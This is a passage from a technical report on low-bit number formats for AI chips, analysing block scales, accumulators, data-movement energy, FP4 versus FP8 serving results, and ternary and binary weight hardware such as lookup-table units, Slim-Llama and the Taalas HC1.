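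### Amazon's claim of 3.5-fold cache compression

In December 2026, Amazon announced that Trainium4 would compress the key-value cache by a factor of 3.5, according to Le Fil IA's *AWS présente Trainium4* (2026), an AI-written summary of Amazon's post. The summary doesn't give the starting format. A cache that starts at 16 bits would shrink to 4.6 bits per value, about what a four-bit code would need with its scales and a few uncompressed tokens, while one that starts at eight bits would shrink to 2.3. A 16-bit start seems more likely because the announcement was about four-bit precision, and in that case the claim is not evidence about caches below four bits.

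Balın's paper on the trellis code built into the chip includes no test on a cache and leaves caches and activations to future work. The finished circuit is a decoder, which expands compressed numbers before they reach the multipliers. The encoder existed only as software in a simulation.

SealKV found no meaningful loss at four bits, which makes the claim more plausible. Speed also seems manageable if the code uses a shorter state. The 50 GB cache in the earlier 100,000-token example contains 25 billion values. At the simulated rates, encoding them would take six minutes with a 16-bit state but 5.4 seconds with a ten-bit state. The shorter state lowers precision on Gaussian data from 3.93 to 3.84 effective bits. Diamant's figure of 98% of the theoretical limit matches the longer state, so a cache encoded during use would probably get closer to 96%.

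### What shorter weights save if activations stay at four bits

Most of these caches save memory and traffic, but the chip still multiplies wider numbers than the cache stores. DeepSeek expands its FP4 entries before attention, so it can use an accurate format that the chip's multipliers don't have to support. Entries in a two-bit cache can be expanded in the same way.

Attention can also run in four bits, but with more risk. SageAttention3 does both of attention's matrix multiplications in NVFP4. Neither multiplication uses the model's weights, so storing the weights in fewer bits can't speed them up. The hardest numbers to round are the attention shares, which set how much each token draws on the others, because most are close to zero. SageAttention3 first stretches each row of shares to fill the format's range, which raises the rounded shares' similarity to the exact ones from 93.3% to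 99.5%.

In the linear layers, using shorter weights shortens only one of the two operands in each multiplication. By the earlier rough count, going from four-bit to two-bit weights while keeping activations at four bits cuts the multiplier's work by at most half, and only on a chip with multipliers built for unequal operands. Shortening both operands to two bits would cut it by three quarters.

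## Costs that do not fall with bit width

Halving operand length cuts a multiplier's work by three quarters, but the chip becomes less than four times as efficient because it also has to fetch operands, apply block scales, add up products and exchange results with other chips. Some of this other work shrinks in proportion to operand length, and some hardly shrinks at all. The multiplier's share of the total therefore falls with each halving, so the next halving saves less.

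### Block scales

An eight-bit scale for every 16 values adds half a bit per value, however short the values are.

| Bits per element | With a scale per 16 values | Saving over four-bit elements | With a scale per 32 values | Saving over four-bit elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | n/a | 4.25 | n/a |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.25 | 1.9-fold |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3-fold | 1.25 | 3.4-fold |

With NVFP4's blocks, going from four bits to one cuts storage threefold rather than fourfold, because each block's scale factor stays the same size. Weights can often use larger blocks, such as ThinkBit's blocks of 128, but activations need small ones because of their outliers.

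Applying scales also requires circuits. A chip can apply a power-of-two scale, as in MXFP4, by adding to an exponent, but NVFP4's fractional scales require multiplication. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) estimates that fractional scales add 21.3% to the area of a matrix unit's compute logic, or 12.6% to the area of the whole unit, including its memory. Moving from blocks of 32 to blocks of 16 adds only 2%.

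Power-of-two scales need less hardware than fractional scales, but they lose too much accuracy at four bits. In *MX-like Tensor Core for LLM Inference with NPU Integration*, Zhao, Ao and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, rounding weights and activations to FP4 in blocks of 16. Power-of-two scales raised perplexity by 45% on average, and fractional scales like NVFP4's raised it by 23%. In the group's circuits, the multiplier for a fractional scale took up to 36% of the compute unit's area. Two-bit elements would probably depend even more on precise scales.

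Scaling uses much less energy when scales are applied less often. *A 95.6-TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator* (Keller, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experimental NVIDIA chip with one scale per 64 values. By Dally's figures, its scaling circuits add only 0.8% to energy use. With four-bit arithmetic, the language model BERT-Base lost 0.7 points of accuracy on a reading test when these circuits were used and 80 points when they were not.

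### Accumulators

The sum of many products needs more bits than each product. *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (Dally, 2023) describes a test chip that can multiply in eight or four bits. In eight-bit mode, the chip adds 32 products at a time into a 21-bit number. In four-bit mode, it adds 64 products at a time into a 14-bit number, which the scale factors widen to 22 bits. In both modes, the chip then adds the result to a 24-bit running sum.

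The sum of 128 products of ternary operands would need nine bits, or about 17 after scaling. The running sum probably could not shrink much, because it has to hold the total of thousands of products.

Zhao and colleagues give formulas for the widths of the exact sum and the accumulator in their floating-point unit, which adds four products at a time. For two FP4 operands, the sum takes 11 bits and the accumulator 20. By the same reasoning, ternary operands would need about four bits for the sum and about 13 for the accumulator. The multiplier would almost disappear, but the accumulator would be only about a third narrower.

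The accumulator was already the largest part of Zhao and colleagues' unit, taking up 39% to 66% of its area. That share is probably lower in data-center chips, which update the running sum less often. According to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026), the matrix units in NVIDIA's and Huawei's chips must now add 64 products at a time to run four-bit formats at twice the eight-bit rate. Longer sums spread the accumulator's area over more products, but each product still needs its own input to the adders.

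The multiplier is also already small at FP4, so a narrower format can remove little of it. The chip multiplies two-bit numbers, each made of one mantissa bit and an implied leading bit, and adds the exponents separately. In the gate-level model that Chen and colleagues used to compare integer and floating-point formats, the multiplier's size grows with the square of these numbers' bit length, so it shrinks fourfold from FP8 to FP4. The adder shrinks only 2.4-fold, from 24 bits to ten.

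### Fetching the operands

Dally's rule of thumb for energy on a chip is that adding uses about 1 femtojoule (a thousandth of a picojoule) per bit, reading from a small memory uses 50 per bit, and moving a bit one millimetre uses 100. If a four-bit multiplication takes as much work as four four-bit additions, it uses about 16 femtojoules, while reading its two operands from a small memory uses 400.

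Chips therefore fetch each operand once and send it to many multipliers. The table assumes that 16 multipliers share every operand and leaves out wires, scales and accumulation.

| Operand length | Multiplication (fJ) | Fetching (fJ) | Fetching's share | Gain from the last halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 64 | 50 | 44% | n/a |
| 4 bits | 16 | 25 | 61% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 bits | 4 | 12.5 | 76% | 2.5-fold |
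| 1 bit | 1 | 6.3 | 86% | 2.3-fold |

As fetching accounts for more of the energy, the gain from each halving of the bit width falls from a factor of four towards two. Over longer distances, the multiplier's energy is trivial compared with the energy used to move the data. Dally puts a round trip across a GPU die at 48 millimetres, or 4.8 picojoules per bit, so sending one four-bit number that far takes as much energy as 1,200 four-bit multiplications.

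### Instructions, rounding and softmax

The energy overhead of an instruction, 30 picojoules in Dally's older figures, doesn't depend on the length of the operands. An eight-bit matrix instruction uses another 160 picojoules for useful work, so the overhead is 16% of the total. If shorter operands halved the energy for useful work and the instruction still did the same number of multiplications, the overhead would rise to 27%. Designers can avoid this by making each instruction do more multiplications.

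Rotating and rounding the activations also takes the same amount of work whether the result has four bits or two, because the chip does most of it on the original 16-bit numbers. A Hadamard rotation takes four additions per value in a group of 16 and 12 per value in a group of 4,096. The chip must then find the largest value in each block, compute the scale and round. This is little work compared with a large matrix multiplication, in which each activation may be used in 8,192 multiply-accumulates, but it runs outside the matrix unit, on general-purpose circuits with much lower throughput. Chen and colleagues leave the rounding circuit out of their cost estimates, which therefore somewhat overstate the advantage of short formats.

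To compute softmax in attention, the chip has to calculate an exponential for every pair of query and key. Each attention head in BERT-Base works with vectors of 64 numbers, so the chip does 128 multiply-accumulates for each exponential, 64 to get the score and 64 to apply it to a value. Suppose, for illustration, that an exponential takes as long as 32 four-bit multiply-accumulates. Exponentials would then take 20% of the time in attention, and 33% if the multiply-accumulates became twice as fast.

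### What the step from eight bits to four gained

Together, these costs determine how much a chip gains from a shorter format. The NVIDIA test chip gives the cleanest measurement of that gain because the same silicon runs both widths.

| | INT8 | INT4 with scales | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per joule, at 0.46 volts | 39.1 | 95.6 | 2.4-fold |
| BERT-Base answers per joule, at 0.67 volts | 745 | 1,734 | 2.3-fold |
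| BERT-Base answers per second | 45 | 88 | 2.0-fold |

The rule that a multiplier's work grows with the square of the operand length would predict a fourfold gain in energy from eight bits to four. One possible explanation for the smaller total gain is that the multipliers' energy fell fourfold while all other energy fell by half. On that assumption, the multipliers take 28% to 36% of the energy in eight-bit mode and 16% to 22% in four-bit mode. These shares come from fitting the totals, not from measuring the multipliers.

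Two estimates for floating-point formats show smaller gains. Chen and colleagues counted logic gates in a matrix unit. Zhao and colleagues ran synthesis software on a small system, including its memory and control processor. Synthesis software turns a circuit description into gates and estimates their area and power.

| Step | What the figure covers | Energy efficiency | Operations per unit of area |
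|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 to scaled INT4, Dally | A working test chip | 2.3 to 2.4 times | 2.0 times |
| MXFP8 to NVFP4, Chen and colleagues | Matrix unit without memory or wiring | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| FP8 to FP4, power-of-two scales, Zhao and colleagues | Small system with memory | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| FP8 to FP4 with fractional scales, Zhao and colleagues | Small system with memory | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |

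In the last row, FP8 keeps its power-of-two scales because fractional ones gave no better accuracy at six bits or more. Fractional scales therefore offset part of the energy saved by moving to FP4. Zhao and colleagues designed their system for phones and similar devices, and its memory and control circuits take up much of the area, so the gain in area may be larger on a GPU. The test chip's figures overstate the gain from short formats, because the chip occupies 0.153 square millimetres and the figures exclude external memory and links to other chips.

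### How much a further halving could gain

If a fraction p of the energy goes into multiplication and a new format makes multiplication s times as efficient, the whole chip becomes more efficient by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If multipliers account for 20% of the total, an illustrative share close to the fit for the test chip, making them four times as efficient would improve overall efficiency 1.18-fold. Removing them entirely would improve it 1.25-fold, the most a multiplier-free circuit could gain by this estimate.

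This limit assumes that the chip's other energy use stays the same. If all of it fell by half, as the energy for fetching operands would, halving the operand width would give a 2.2-fold gain. A two-bit version of the test chip would probably gain between 1.2-fold and 2.2-fold, depending on how much of its remaining energy goes into moving operands and how much into sums, scales and control.

The same formula applies to decode, with bytes in place of energy. Suppose weights make up 60% of the bytes a chip reads for each step and caches make up most of the rest. This share is also illustrative, because the actual share depends on batch size and text length.

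| Change to the weights | Bytes left | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many bytes | 70% | 1.43-fold |
| From 4.5 to 2.5 bits (two-bit elements with scales) | 73% | 1.36-fold |
| From 4.5 to 1.5 bits (one-bit elements with scales) | 60% | 1.67-fold |
| No bytes at all | 40% | 2.5-fold |

The limit is looser in decode, so storing numbers in fewer bits can gain more there than computing with fewer bits can gain in energy. But a busy server reads one set of weights for many users and a separate cache for each user, so weights can make up well under 60% of the data it reads.

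### Inkling 2 Small

The training of Inkling 2 Small shows the same limit in a real workload. NVFP4 has three times the peak rate of MXFP8, but Thinking Machines Lab's NVFP4 recipe made pretraining only 8% faster and reinforcement learning 20% faster than using MXFP8 throughout.

The lab used NVFP4 only in the forward passes of the expert layers. In backward passes, random rounding errors average out over the many tokens in a batch, but errors in a consistent direction can build up across layers and training steps. The lab therefore kept backward passes in MXFP8 and rounded stochastically.

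For each weight matrix, a training step does one multiplication in the forward pass and two of equal size in the backward pass. Using four bits only in the forward pass can therefore speed up at most a third of this arithmetic. If the whole run consisted of these multiplications, tripling the speed of the forward ones would make the run 29% faster.

The measured speedups imply much smaller shares. If the work that took a fraction p of the original time became three times as fast, the time saved is two thirds of p. An 8% speedup saves 7.4% of the time, so p is 11%.

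| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Measured speedup | 8% | 20% |
| Share of the original time that became three times as fast | 11% | 25% |
| Share of the new time that this work still takes | 4% | 10% |
| Further gain from doubling its speed again | 2% | 5% |
| Further gain if it took no time at all | 4% | 11% |

By this estimate, replacing NVFP4 with a format that doubled multiplication speed would make pretraining about 2% faster. The lab could gain more by moving other layers or the backward passes to four bits.

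The estimate assumes that the four-bit work reached its full threefold speedup, which is unlikely. If that work originally took 20% of the run time, a 1.6-fold speedup would produce the same result. The four-bit work would then take up a larger share of the remaining time, so a faster format would help more.

Reinforcement learning gained more because the model generates tens of thousands of tokens per attempt, using only forward passes. The chip has to load weights for each new token, so speed depends on the stored size of the weights as well as on the arithmetic. An NVFP4 weight takes 4.5 bits and an MXFP8 weight takes 8.25, which is 1.83 times as many. If faster weight loading explained the whole gain, loading would have taken 37% of the original time. Cutting the weights to 2.5 bits each would then make reinforcement learning another 12% faster.

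The whole model file shrinks less than its expert weights do. RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small* lists the model's NVFP4 version at about 393 GB for 594 billion parameters, or 5.3 bits per parameter.

Communication between chips also limited the gain. In a mixture-of-experts model on many GPUs, each token's activations travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back. Using fewer bits for the weights doesn't reduce this traffic. Once Thinking Machines Lab had sped up the arithmetic, communication became a bottleneck, and the lab had to use fewer bits for the transmitted numbers too. The 8% and 20% figures are for the complete recipe, so part of those gains may come from faster communication rather than four-bit multiplication.

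### FP4 and FP8 in served models

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark of how fast chips serve trained models. Its *MI355X* page compares FP4 and FP8 versions of the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 Pro on an AMD accelerator.

| Tokens per second for each user | FP4 tokens per second per chip | FP8 tokens per second per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4,294 | 20 | 210 |
| 67 | 1,733 | 20 | 85 |
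| 100 | 851 | 20 | 42 |

These ratios are too large for the number format alone to explain. FP8 takes about twice as many bytes as FP4, and even the squared rule for multipliers allows only a fourfold difference in arithmetic. Every row of the FP8 column uses the same result, measured at about eight simultaneous requests, whereas the FP4 runs handled up to 512. In the last row, both runs handled about eight requests and FP4 was still 42 times as fast, so the FP8 software was probably poorly tuned. SemiAnalysis also lets each format use its best available set-up, which may include speculative decoding, a technique that drafts several tokens ahead and has the model check them together.

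Amazon's Trainium3 multiplies FP4 numbers no faster than FP8 numbers, and NVIDIA's GB300 has six times Trainium3's peak FP4 throughput. Yet *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than the GB300 on recorded coding-agent sessions, at every response speed compared. Of the accelerators tested, only NVIDIA's newer Rubin did better.

The researchers attribute the result to Amazon's low hardware costs and to design choices such as memory circuits that reach full bandwidth even with small transfers. The comparison is per dollar, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Amazon's engineers also helped validate the experiments. Still, the comparison shows that a large lead in peak four-bit arithmetic doesn't necessarily make a model cheaper to serve.

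### Redesigning the overheads

Engineers can reduce overheads too, so their current shares don't set a permanent limit. As Chen, Shan and Gao point out, each generation of NVIDIA chips since 2017 has added hardware for the bottleneck the previous one exposed. Hopper gained a unit for moving blocks of data between memories, and Blackwell gained a dedicated memory for accumulation.

Some of the designs that need less area and power keep the operands at four bits and change only how the chip applies scales. *MFSA* (2026) splits each fractional scale into a power of two and a remainder, sums the products, then multiplies the total by the remainder once. Supporting both MXFP4 and NVFP4 this way adds 11.8% to the area of its matrix unit and 7.3% to the power, compared with 25.1% and 24.0% for a design with a second accumulator.

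Larger blocks also save area and power. Huawei's HiF4 covers a 64-long sum with one group of values, while NVFP4 needs four. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* reports that adding HiF4 to an existing unit takes about a third of the area that adding NVFP4 does, and that HiF4 uses 10% less power.

Replacing floating-point elements with integers saves even more energy. In Chen and colleagues' model, an integer format with NVFP4's blocks and scales uses 38% less energy than NVFP4 at the same bit width. This 1.6-fold gain in efficiency is close to the 1.8-fold gain from moving from MXFP8 to NVFP4. However, the integer format needs rotation to match NVFP4's accuracy, and the model doesn't include the overhead of rotating the activations.

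Estimates of the circuit area a new format would add depend heavily on the baseline. Two designs let each block choose between a floating-point and an integer grid. *MixFP4* (2026) puts the extra area at 3.1% of a matrix unit's compute circuits, while *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (2026) puts it at 66.6%. The larger figure is relative to a minimal unit that handles only NVFP4. GPUs already contain circuits for several formats, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to them. *MixFP4* also notes that the extra area is an even smaller share of the whole chip, which includes storage and control circuits. The saving from narrower multipliers would be a smaller share of the whole chip for the same reason.

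Most of these improvements would benefit four-bit chips immediately. If multipliers use 20% of a chip's energy, halving the rest makes the chip 1.67 times as efficient and need not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing the multipliers would make it at most 1.25 times as efficient. Once the other energy use is halved, the multipliers' share rises to a third, and removing them could make the chip up to 1.5 times as efficient. Narrower arithmetic therefore becomes more attractive after designers have reduced the other energy use.

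## Chips built to multiply ternary and binary weights

A chip for ternary weights needs no multipliers. By the earlier estimate, removing the multipliers from a four-bit chip would make it at most 1.25 times as efficient, but designers of ternary and binary hardware and software report gains from about 1.3-fold to more than 90-fold. These gains vary so much mainly because the designers use different baselines, from fast two-bit software to unoptimized programs that treat ternary weights as floating-point numbers.

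### Adding, counting and looking up

Suppose a layer has the activations 5, −3, 2 and 7 and the weights +1, 0, −1 and +1. An ordinary matrix unit multiplies each pair and adds the products, which gives 5 + 0 − 2 + 7 = 10. A ternary unit replaces each multiplier with a small selector that passes on the activation if the weight is +1, its negative if the weight is −1, and zero if the weight is 0. Adding the selectors' outputs gives the same total, so the unit still needs adders that handle the activations at their full bit width.

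If the activations are also either −1 or +1, each operand fits in one bit, with 1 standing for +1 and 0 for −1. The product of two such numbers is +1 if their bits match and −1 if they differ, so an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 for matching bits, can multiply them. For example, with activations +1, −1, −1 and +1 (1001) and weights +1, +1, −1 and +1 (1101), four XNOR gates output 1011. That is three matches and one mismatch, so the dot product is 3 − 1 = 2.

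NVIDIA's one-bit mode in the Turing generation used this method. The method suits language models poorly because they lose too much accuracy with one-bit activations. A chip can process longer activations one bit position at a time, but eight-bit activations then take eight passes.

Lookup tables cope better with long activations. Four one-bit weights have only 16 combinations, so a chip can compute all 16 possible dot products with the same four activations in advance and look up the one it needs. Half of these results are the negatives of the other half. Mo, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *LUT Tensor Core*, use this to store only eight. For the activations 5, −3, 2 and 7, the table is:

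| Signs of the weights | Sum | Signs of the weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 11 | + − + + | 17 |
| + + + − | −3 | + − + − | 3 |
| + + − + | 7 | + − − + | 13 |
| + + − − | −7 | + − − − | −1 |

For the weights − − + −, the chip looks up the entry for + + − + and flips its sign. Ternary weights take two lookups, because each is half the sum of two one-bit weights: +1 is (1 + 1)/2, 0 is (1 − 1)/2 and −1 is (−1 − 1)/2. The weights +1, 0, −1 and +1 split into + + − + and + − − +. The entries for these are 7 and 13, and half their sum is 10, as before.

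Filling the table also takes additions, so the method saves work only if many columns of weights use the same table. In Mo and colleagues' preferred layout, 64 columns share each one. Groups of four activations work well because each additional activation doubles the table's size, while smaller groups leave more sums for the adders. Earlier designs also built the same table separately in each unit, which means 3,072 copies for a matrix with 12,288 columns if each unit handles four. Mo and colleagues compute each table once, as part of the preceding operation, and send it to all the units.

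### Packing ternary weights

Memory comes in whole bits, so the simplest packing uses two bits for each ternary weight and leaves one of the four codes unused. A denser packing fits five weights in a byte, or 1.6 bits per weight, since five ternary digits have 3⁵ = 243 combinations and a byte has 256. If −1, 0 and +1 are written as the digits 0, 1 and 2, the weights +1, 0, −1, +1 and 0 become the base-three number 21021, which is 196 in decimal. Models usually group weights by 128, which is not a multiple of five, so each group needs 26 bytes, or 1.625 bits per weight.

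Splitting a byte into base-three digits takes more work than splitting it into two-bit codes. *Spectra 1.1* (2025) offers both packings for CPUs but uses the two-bit one for its GPU routine. The hardware must also handle the weights' scales. *Three Birds, One Stone* proposes an accelerator that reads 64 ternary weights and their scales as one 16-byte unit, which comes to two bits per weight including the scales.

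The limit of 1.58 bits per ternary weight applies only if the three values are equally common. In *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) found that zeros made up between 29.7% and 51.5% of the weights in each of 29 ternary models. The three Intel researchers designed a format, BITCOS, that uses fewer bits when zeros are more common. It stores a map with one bit per weight to mark which are nonzero, then a sign bit for each nonzero weight. The weights +1, 0, −1 and +1 need the map 1011 and three sign bits, seven bits in all.

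If a fraction z of the weights is zero, BITCOS takes 2 − z bits per weight, which beats five weights per byte once z exceeds 37.5%, as it did in 26 of the 29 models. The sparsest, a version of Qwen3-1.7B, took 1.485 bits per weight, or 1.61 including its scales. With this share of zeros and equal numbers of +1 and −1, the theoretical minimum also rounds to 1.485, so better packing alone could save almost nothing more on that model. In PrismML's first 27-billion-parameter Bonsai, one of the three exceptions, fewer than 30% of the weights are zero, and BITCOS takes 1.70 bits per weight.

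Georganas and colleagues then measured how fast seven ternary models generated text for a single user. They compared the results with their own two-bit routine, which was already about as fast as the popular program llama.cpp or faster.

| Intel processor | Speed relative to two-bit storage |
|---|---|
| 64-core server CPU | 1.10 to 1.18 times |
| 24-core desktop CPU | 1.02 to 1.15 times |
| Integrated GPU | 1.09 to 1.22 times |
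| Separate graphics card | 1.02 to 1.27 times |
| 8-core laptop CPU | Slower on every model |

The highest figure should be read with some caution, because when the group timed one large matrix multiplication on the same graphics card, BITCOS was only 1.01 to 1.12 times as fast at the shares of zeros found in real models. On the laptop CPU, unpacking was the bottleneck. The memory could deliver about 108 GB per second, but with 40% zeros the BITCOS routine processed only 29 GB per second, compared with 75 for the two-bit routine.

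All of these processors still multiply by each weight, after expanding it to 16 bits on the server CPU and the GPUs or to eight bits on the two smaller CPUs. The speedup comes entirely from reading fewer bytes.

### Ternary software on ordinary CPUs

The largest reported gains come from software. In *Litespark Inference For CPUs*, Dade, Morri and colleagues (2026) ran a 2-billion-parameter BitNet model 18 times as fast as the standard PyTorch library on Apple's chips, and up to 96 times as fast on Intel and AMD processors. PyTorch is a very weak baseline because it treats the ternary weights as ordinary floating-point numbers.

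Dade and colleagues' routines store each weight as an eight-bit integer and multiply it using the CPU's standard dot-product instructions, even though the paper describes the method as replacing multiplication with addition and subtraction. The reported memory figure of about 556 MB for the weights also can't be right, because 2 billion eight-bit weights take 2 GB.

Microsoft's own program for BitNet models, bitnet.cpp, achieves smaller speedups. According to Repo Explainer's *BitNet*, it runs 2.4 to 6.2 times as fast as 16-bit software on Intel and AMD processors and 1.4 to 5.1 times as fast on ARM processors. Two-bit weights take up an eighth of the space of 16-bit weights, so reduced memory traffic could account for even the largest of these speedups.

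### A lookup-table unit for GPUs

Existing processors expand ternary weights before multiplying, so *Hardware Generation and Exploration of Lookup Table-Based Accelerators for 1.58-bit LLM Inference* (2026) argues that only new circuits can achieve the arithmetic savings.

LUT Tensor Core is the most thoroughly evaluated proposal for adding such circuits to a GPU. Mo and colleagues wrote the circuit in a hardware description language, used synthesis software to estimate its area and power in a 28-nanometre process, and simulated NVIDIA GPUs containing it, but did not fabricate a chip. With one-bit weights, the lookup unit used a quarter to a sixth of the area and power of a conventional tensor core.

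The area advantage over multipliers shrinks as the weights get longer. In tests with 16-bit activations, a circuit that only adds was smaller than multipliers for one- and two-bit weights but not for longer ones. A conventional lookup design also had no advantage above two bits, while Mo and colleagues' lookup design kept one up to six bits.

In their results for a 3-billion-parameter BitNet model, the gain depends heavily on which conventional tensor core is the baseline. The table gives the gain of the largest lookup version over each one, with area and power adjusted to the same manufacturing process.

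| Conventional tensor core | Operations per unit of area | Energy efficiency | Generation speed, batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 in FP16 | 20.9 times | 11 times | 5.5 times |
| A100 in INT8 | 3.5 times | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |
| H100 in FP8 | 2.0 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

In the FP16 comparison, the conventional GPU also runs a different model, a 16-bit Llama. The FP8 comparison is the fairest because the two tensor cores have nearly the same area and run the same model. But even there, the simulated GPU with lookup tables has twice the usual register capacity, which it needs to work on blocks large enough to keep the lookup units busy. The area figures cover only the tensor cores, so they exclude these extra registers.

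### Custom chips and FPGAs

Slim-Llama, a fabricated chip described in *A 4.69mW LLM Processor with Binary/Ternary Weights for Billion-Parameter Llama Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), combines lookup tables with zero skipping. In one mode, each table handles three one-bit weights at once. In the other, the chip skips zero weights and processes the rest one at a time, which is faster when more than about 38% of the weights are zero.

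The chip creates most of these zeros itself by reusing earlier results. In the lookup example, the weights + + − + gave 7. The weights + + − − differ only in the last position, so the chip can subtract 14, twice the last activation, to get −7 without redoing the rest. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this let the chip skip at least 62% of the operations.

Addition is the main remaining use of power. Kim and colleagues found that the adders take about half the power in multiplication with binary weights. They reordered the weights to group similar patterns, so the adders' inputs changed less often and the chip used 21% less power. TechRadar's *Slim-Llama is an LLM ASIC processor that can tackle 3-bllion parameters* reports a power draw of 4.69 to 82 milliwatts and a latency of 489 milliseconds with a 3-billion-parameter model. Kim and colleagues ran their Llama test at 50 MHz, a small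 fraction of a data-center GPU's clock speed, so a much faster design might not be as efficient.

Most other designs run on FPGAs, chips whose logic can be rewired after manufacture, or exist only in simulation. *PD-Swap* (2025) describes several table-lookup designs on a small AMD board that run ternary language models on 5 to 7 watts, at speeds competitive with eight-bit designs. These designs leave most of the FPGA's built-in multipliers idle but run short of the general logic and memory that hold the tables. A GPU maker would face a similar problem, because lookup units would compete for chip area with multipliers that other models still need.

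In *Implementation and Evaluation of BitNet Inference on a CGLA by Signed-Int4 Instructions*, Ando and Nakashima (2026) took the opposite approach and ran BitNet on four-bit multipliers. Each ternary weight occupies a four-bit slot, and each eight-bit activation is split into two four-bit parts, so 100 becomes 6 × 16 + 4. The unit multiplies both parts by the weight, then shifts and adds the results. This takes two multiplications per weight, but other models can use the same instruction. Their FPGA version generated 2.52 tokens per second, with most of the work still done on the host processor. They project 0.39 nanoseconds per product for a 28-nanometre chip.

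Gains are smaller when the baseline is another low-bit accelerator. *TENET* (2025) simulates a 3-billion-parameter BitNet model to compare its ternary design with LUT Tensor Core and BitFusion, an older low-bit design, at equal throughput. The *TENET* design was on average 1.49 times as fast and 1.57 times as energy-efficient. Most of these gains came from reading less external memory, so they are little evidence about ternary arithmetic. *Platinum* (2025) proposes another lookup-table chip, with a separate path for ternary weights that improves on its general one.

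### Phone processors

Qualcomm introduced support for INT2, a two-bit integer format, in its Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 phone chip. INT2 has four codes, enough for the three values of a ternary weight. In September 2026, Qualcomm (2026) listed INT2, INT4, INT8, FP8 and FP16, but not FP4, for the AI processor in its phone chips.

A chip can support INT2 without multiplying it faster than INT4. Android Authority reports that Qualcomm's claim of 50% faster prefill on its next phone processor applies to INT4 models.

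MediaTek advertises that its Dimensity 9500 supports BitNet's 1.58-bit models. SemiWiki reports that this reduces energy use by 33%, a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. That gain is close to the results of the better-controlled simulations and far below the headline figures from research.

### The Taalas HC1

The start-up Taalas has built low-bit weights permanently into a chip. *The path to ubiquitous AI* (Bajic) describes the company's HC1, which has Llama 3.1 8B wired into its silicon in a mixture of three-bit and six-bit weights. Users can adjust the model only through small added sets of weights. ROM4AI (2026) lists a 6-nanometre process for the chip and an area of 815 square millimetres, about as large as the biggest GPU dies.

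Bajic reports 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times the speed of the fastest competing system, at a tenth of the power. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions in a test of the public demonstration. The speed comes mainly from keeping the weights beside the circuits that use them, which avoids fetching them from external memory. These figures therefore don't measure how much accelerators can gain from three-bit arithmetic.

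Bajic acknowledges that the short weights cause "some quality degradations relative to GPU benchmarks" and writes that the second-generation chip, HC2, will use standard four-bit floating point to address them. Quality may not be the only reason for the change. Taalas chose its own three-bit format because no standard for low-precision weights existed when the design began. Developers now release models with four-bit weights, and a chip with a standard format can use those weights without rounding them again.

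Outside opinion on the quality loss is mixed. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* found that the rounding clearly harmed the model but said better rounding would be the easy part of the next version. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* said the effect on complex tasks was still unclear. Balın's three-bit version of the same Llama model lost less than a point on zero-shot tests, so rounding to three bits need not do much damage if the encoding is better.

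Taalas had an unusually strong reason to use few bits per weight, because its chip holds the whole model and every extra bit takes up silicon. Its move to four bits is therefore better evidence against three-bit weights than a similar choice by a GPU maker would be. AMD agreed to buy the company in August 2026 and said it would combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2026). In November it was still unclear how AMD would do so, according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026).

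### Comparing ternary units with FP4

The next table sets the main results beside their baselines.

| Design | Model | Status | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slim-Llama | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Fabricated | 4.69 to 82 mW | n/a |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Fabricated, 6 nm | Nearly 10 times as fast | Fastest rival system |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9500 | BitNet | On sale | 33% less energy | n/a |
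| Designs in *PD-Swap* | BitNet type | Running on FPGAs | Similar speed at 5 to 7 W | INT8 designs |
| Ando and Nakashima | BitNet | Running on an FPGA | 2.52 tokens per second | n/a |
| LUT Tensor Core | BitNet, 3 billion | Simulated, 28 nm | 2.1 times as fast, 1.4 times as efficient | FP8 unit of nearly equal area |
| *TENET* | BitNet, 3 billion | Simulated | 1.5 times as fast, 1.6 times as efficient | Low-bit designs of equal throughput |
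| BITCOS | Seven ternary models | Software on existing chips | Up to 1.27 times as fast | Two-bit software |

None of these baselines is a well-designed FP4 unit of equal area, and nobody appears to have published that comparison. Both kinds of unit have been compared with FP8, however, which allows an indirect estimate. Mo and colleagues' lookup unit does 2.0 times as many operations per unit of area as an FP8 tensor core and is 1.4 times as energy-efficient. In the studies by Chen and Zhao and their colleagues, moving from FP8 to FP4 multiplied operations per unit of area by 1.1 to 1.9 and energy efficiency by 1.4 to 1.8. The studies used different circuits and counted different parts of the chip, so the results don't show which unit is better. They suggest that a ternary unit with eight-bit activations would have at most a small advantage over FP4, and might have none.

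Slim-Llama, LUT Tensor Core, and Ando and Nakashima's design all use activations of at least eight bits. A two-bit weight and an eight-bit activation total ten bits, while a pair of FP4 numbers totals eight, or nine with NVFP4's scales. The ternary unit therefore saves work on multiplication but has to fetch slightly more data for each pair, unless it reuses activations more often.

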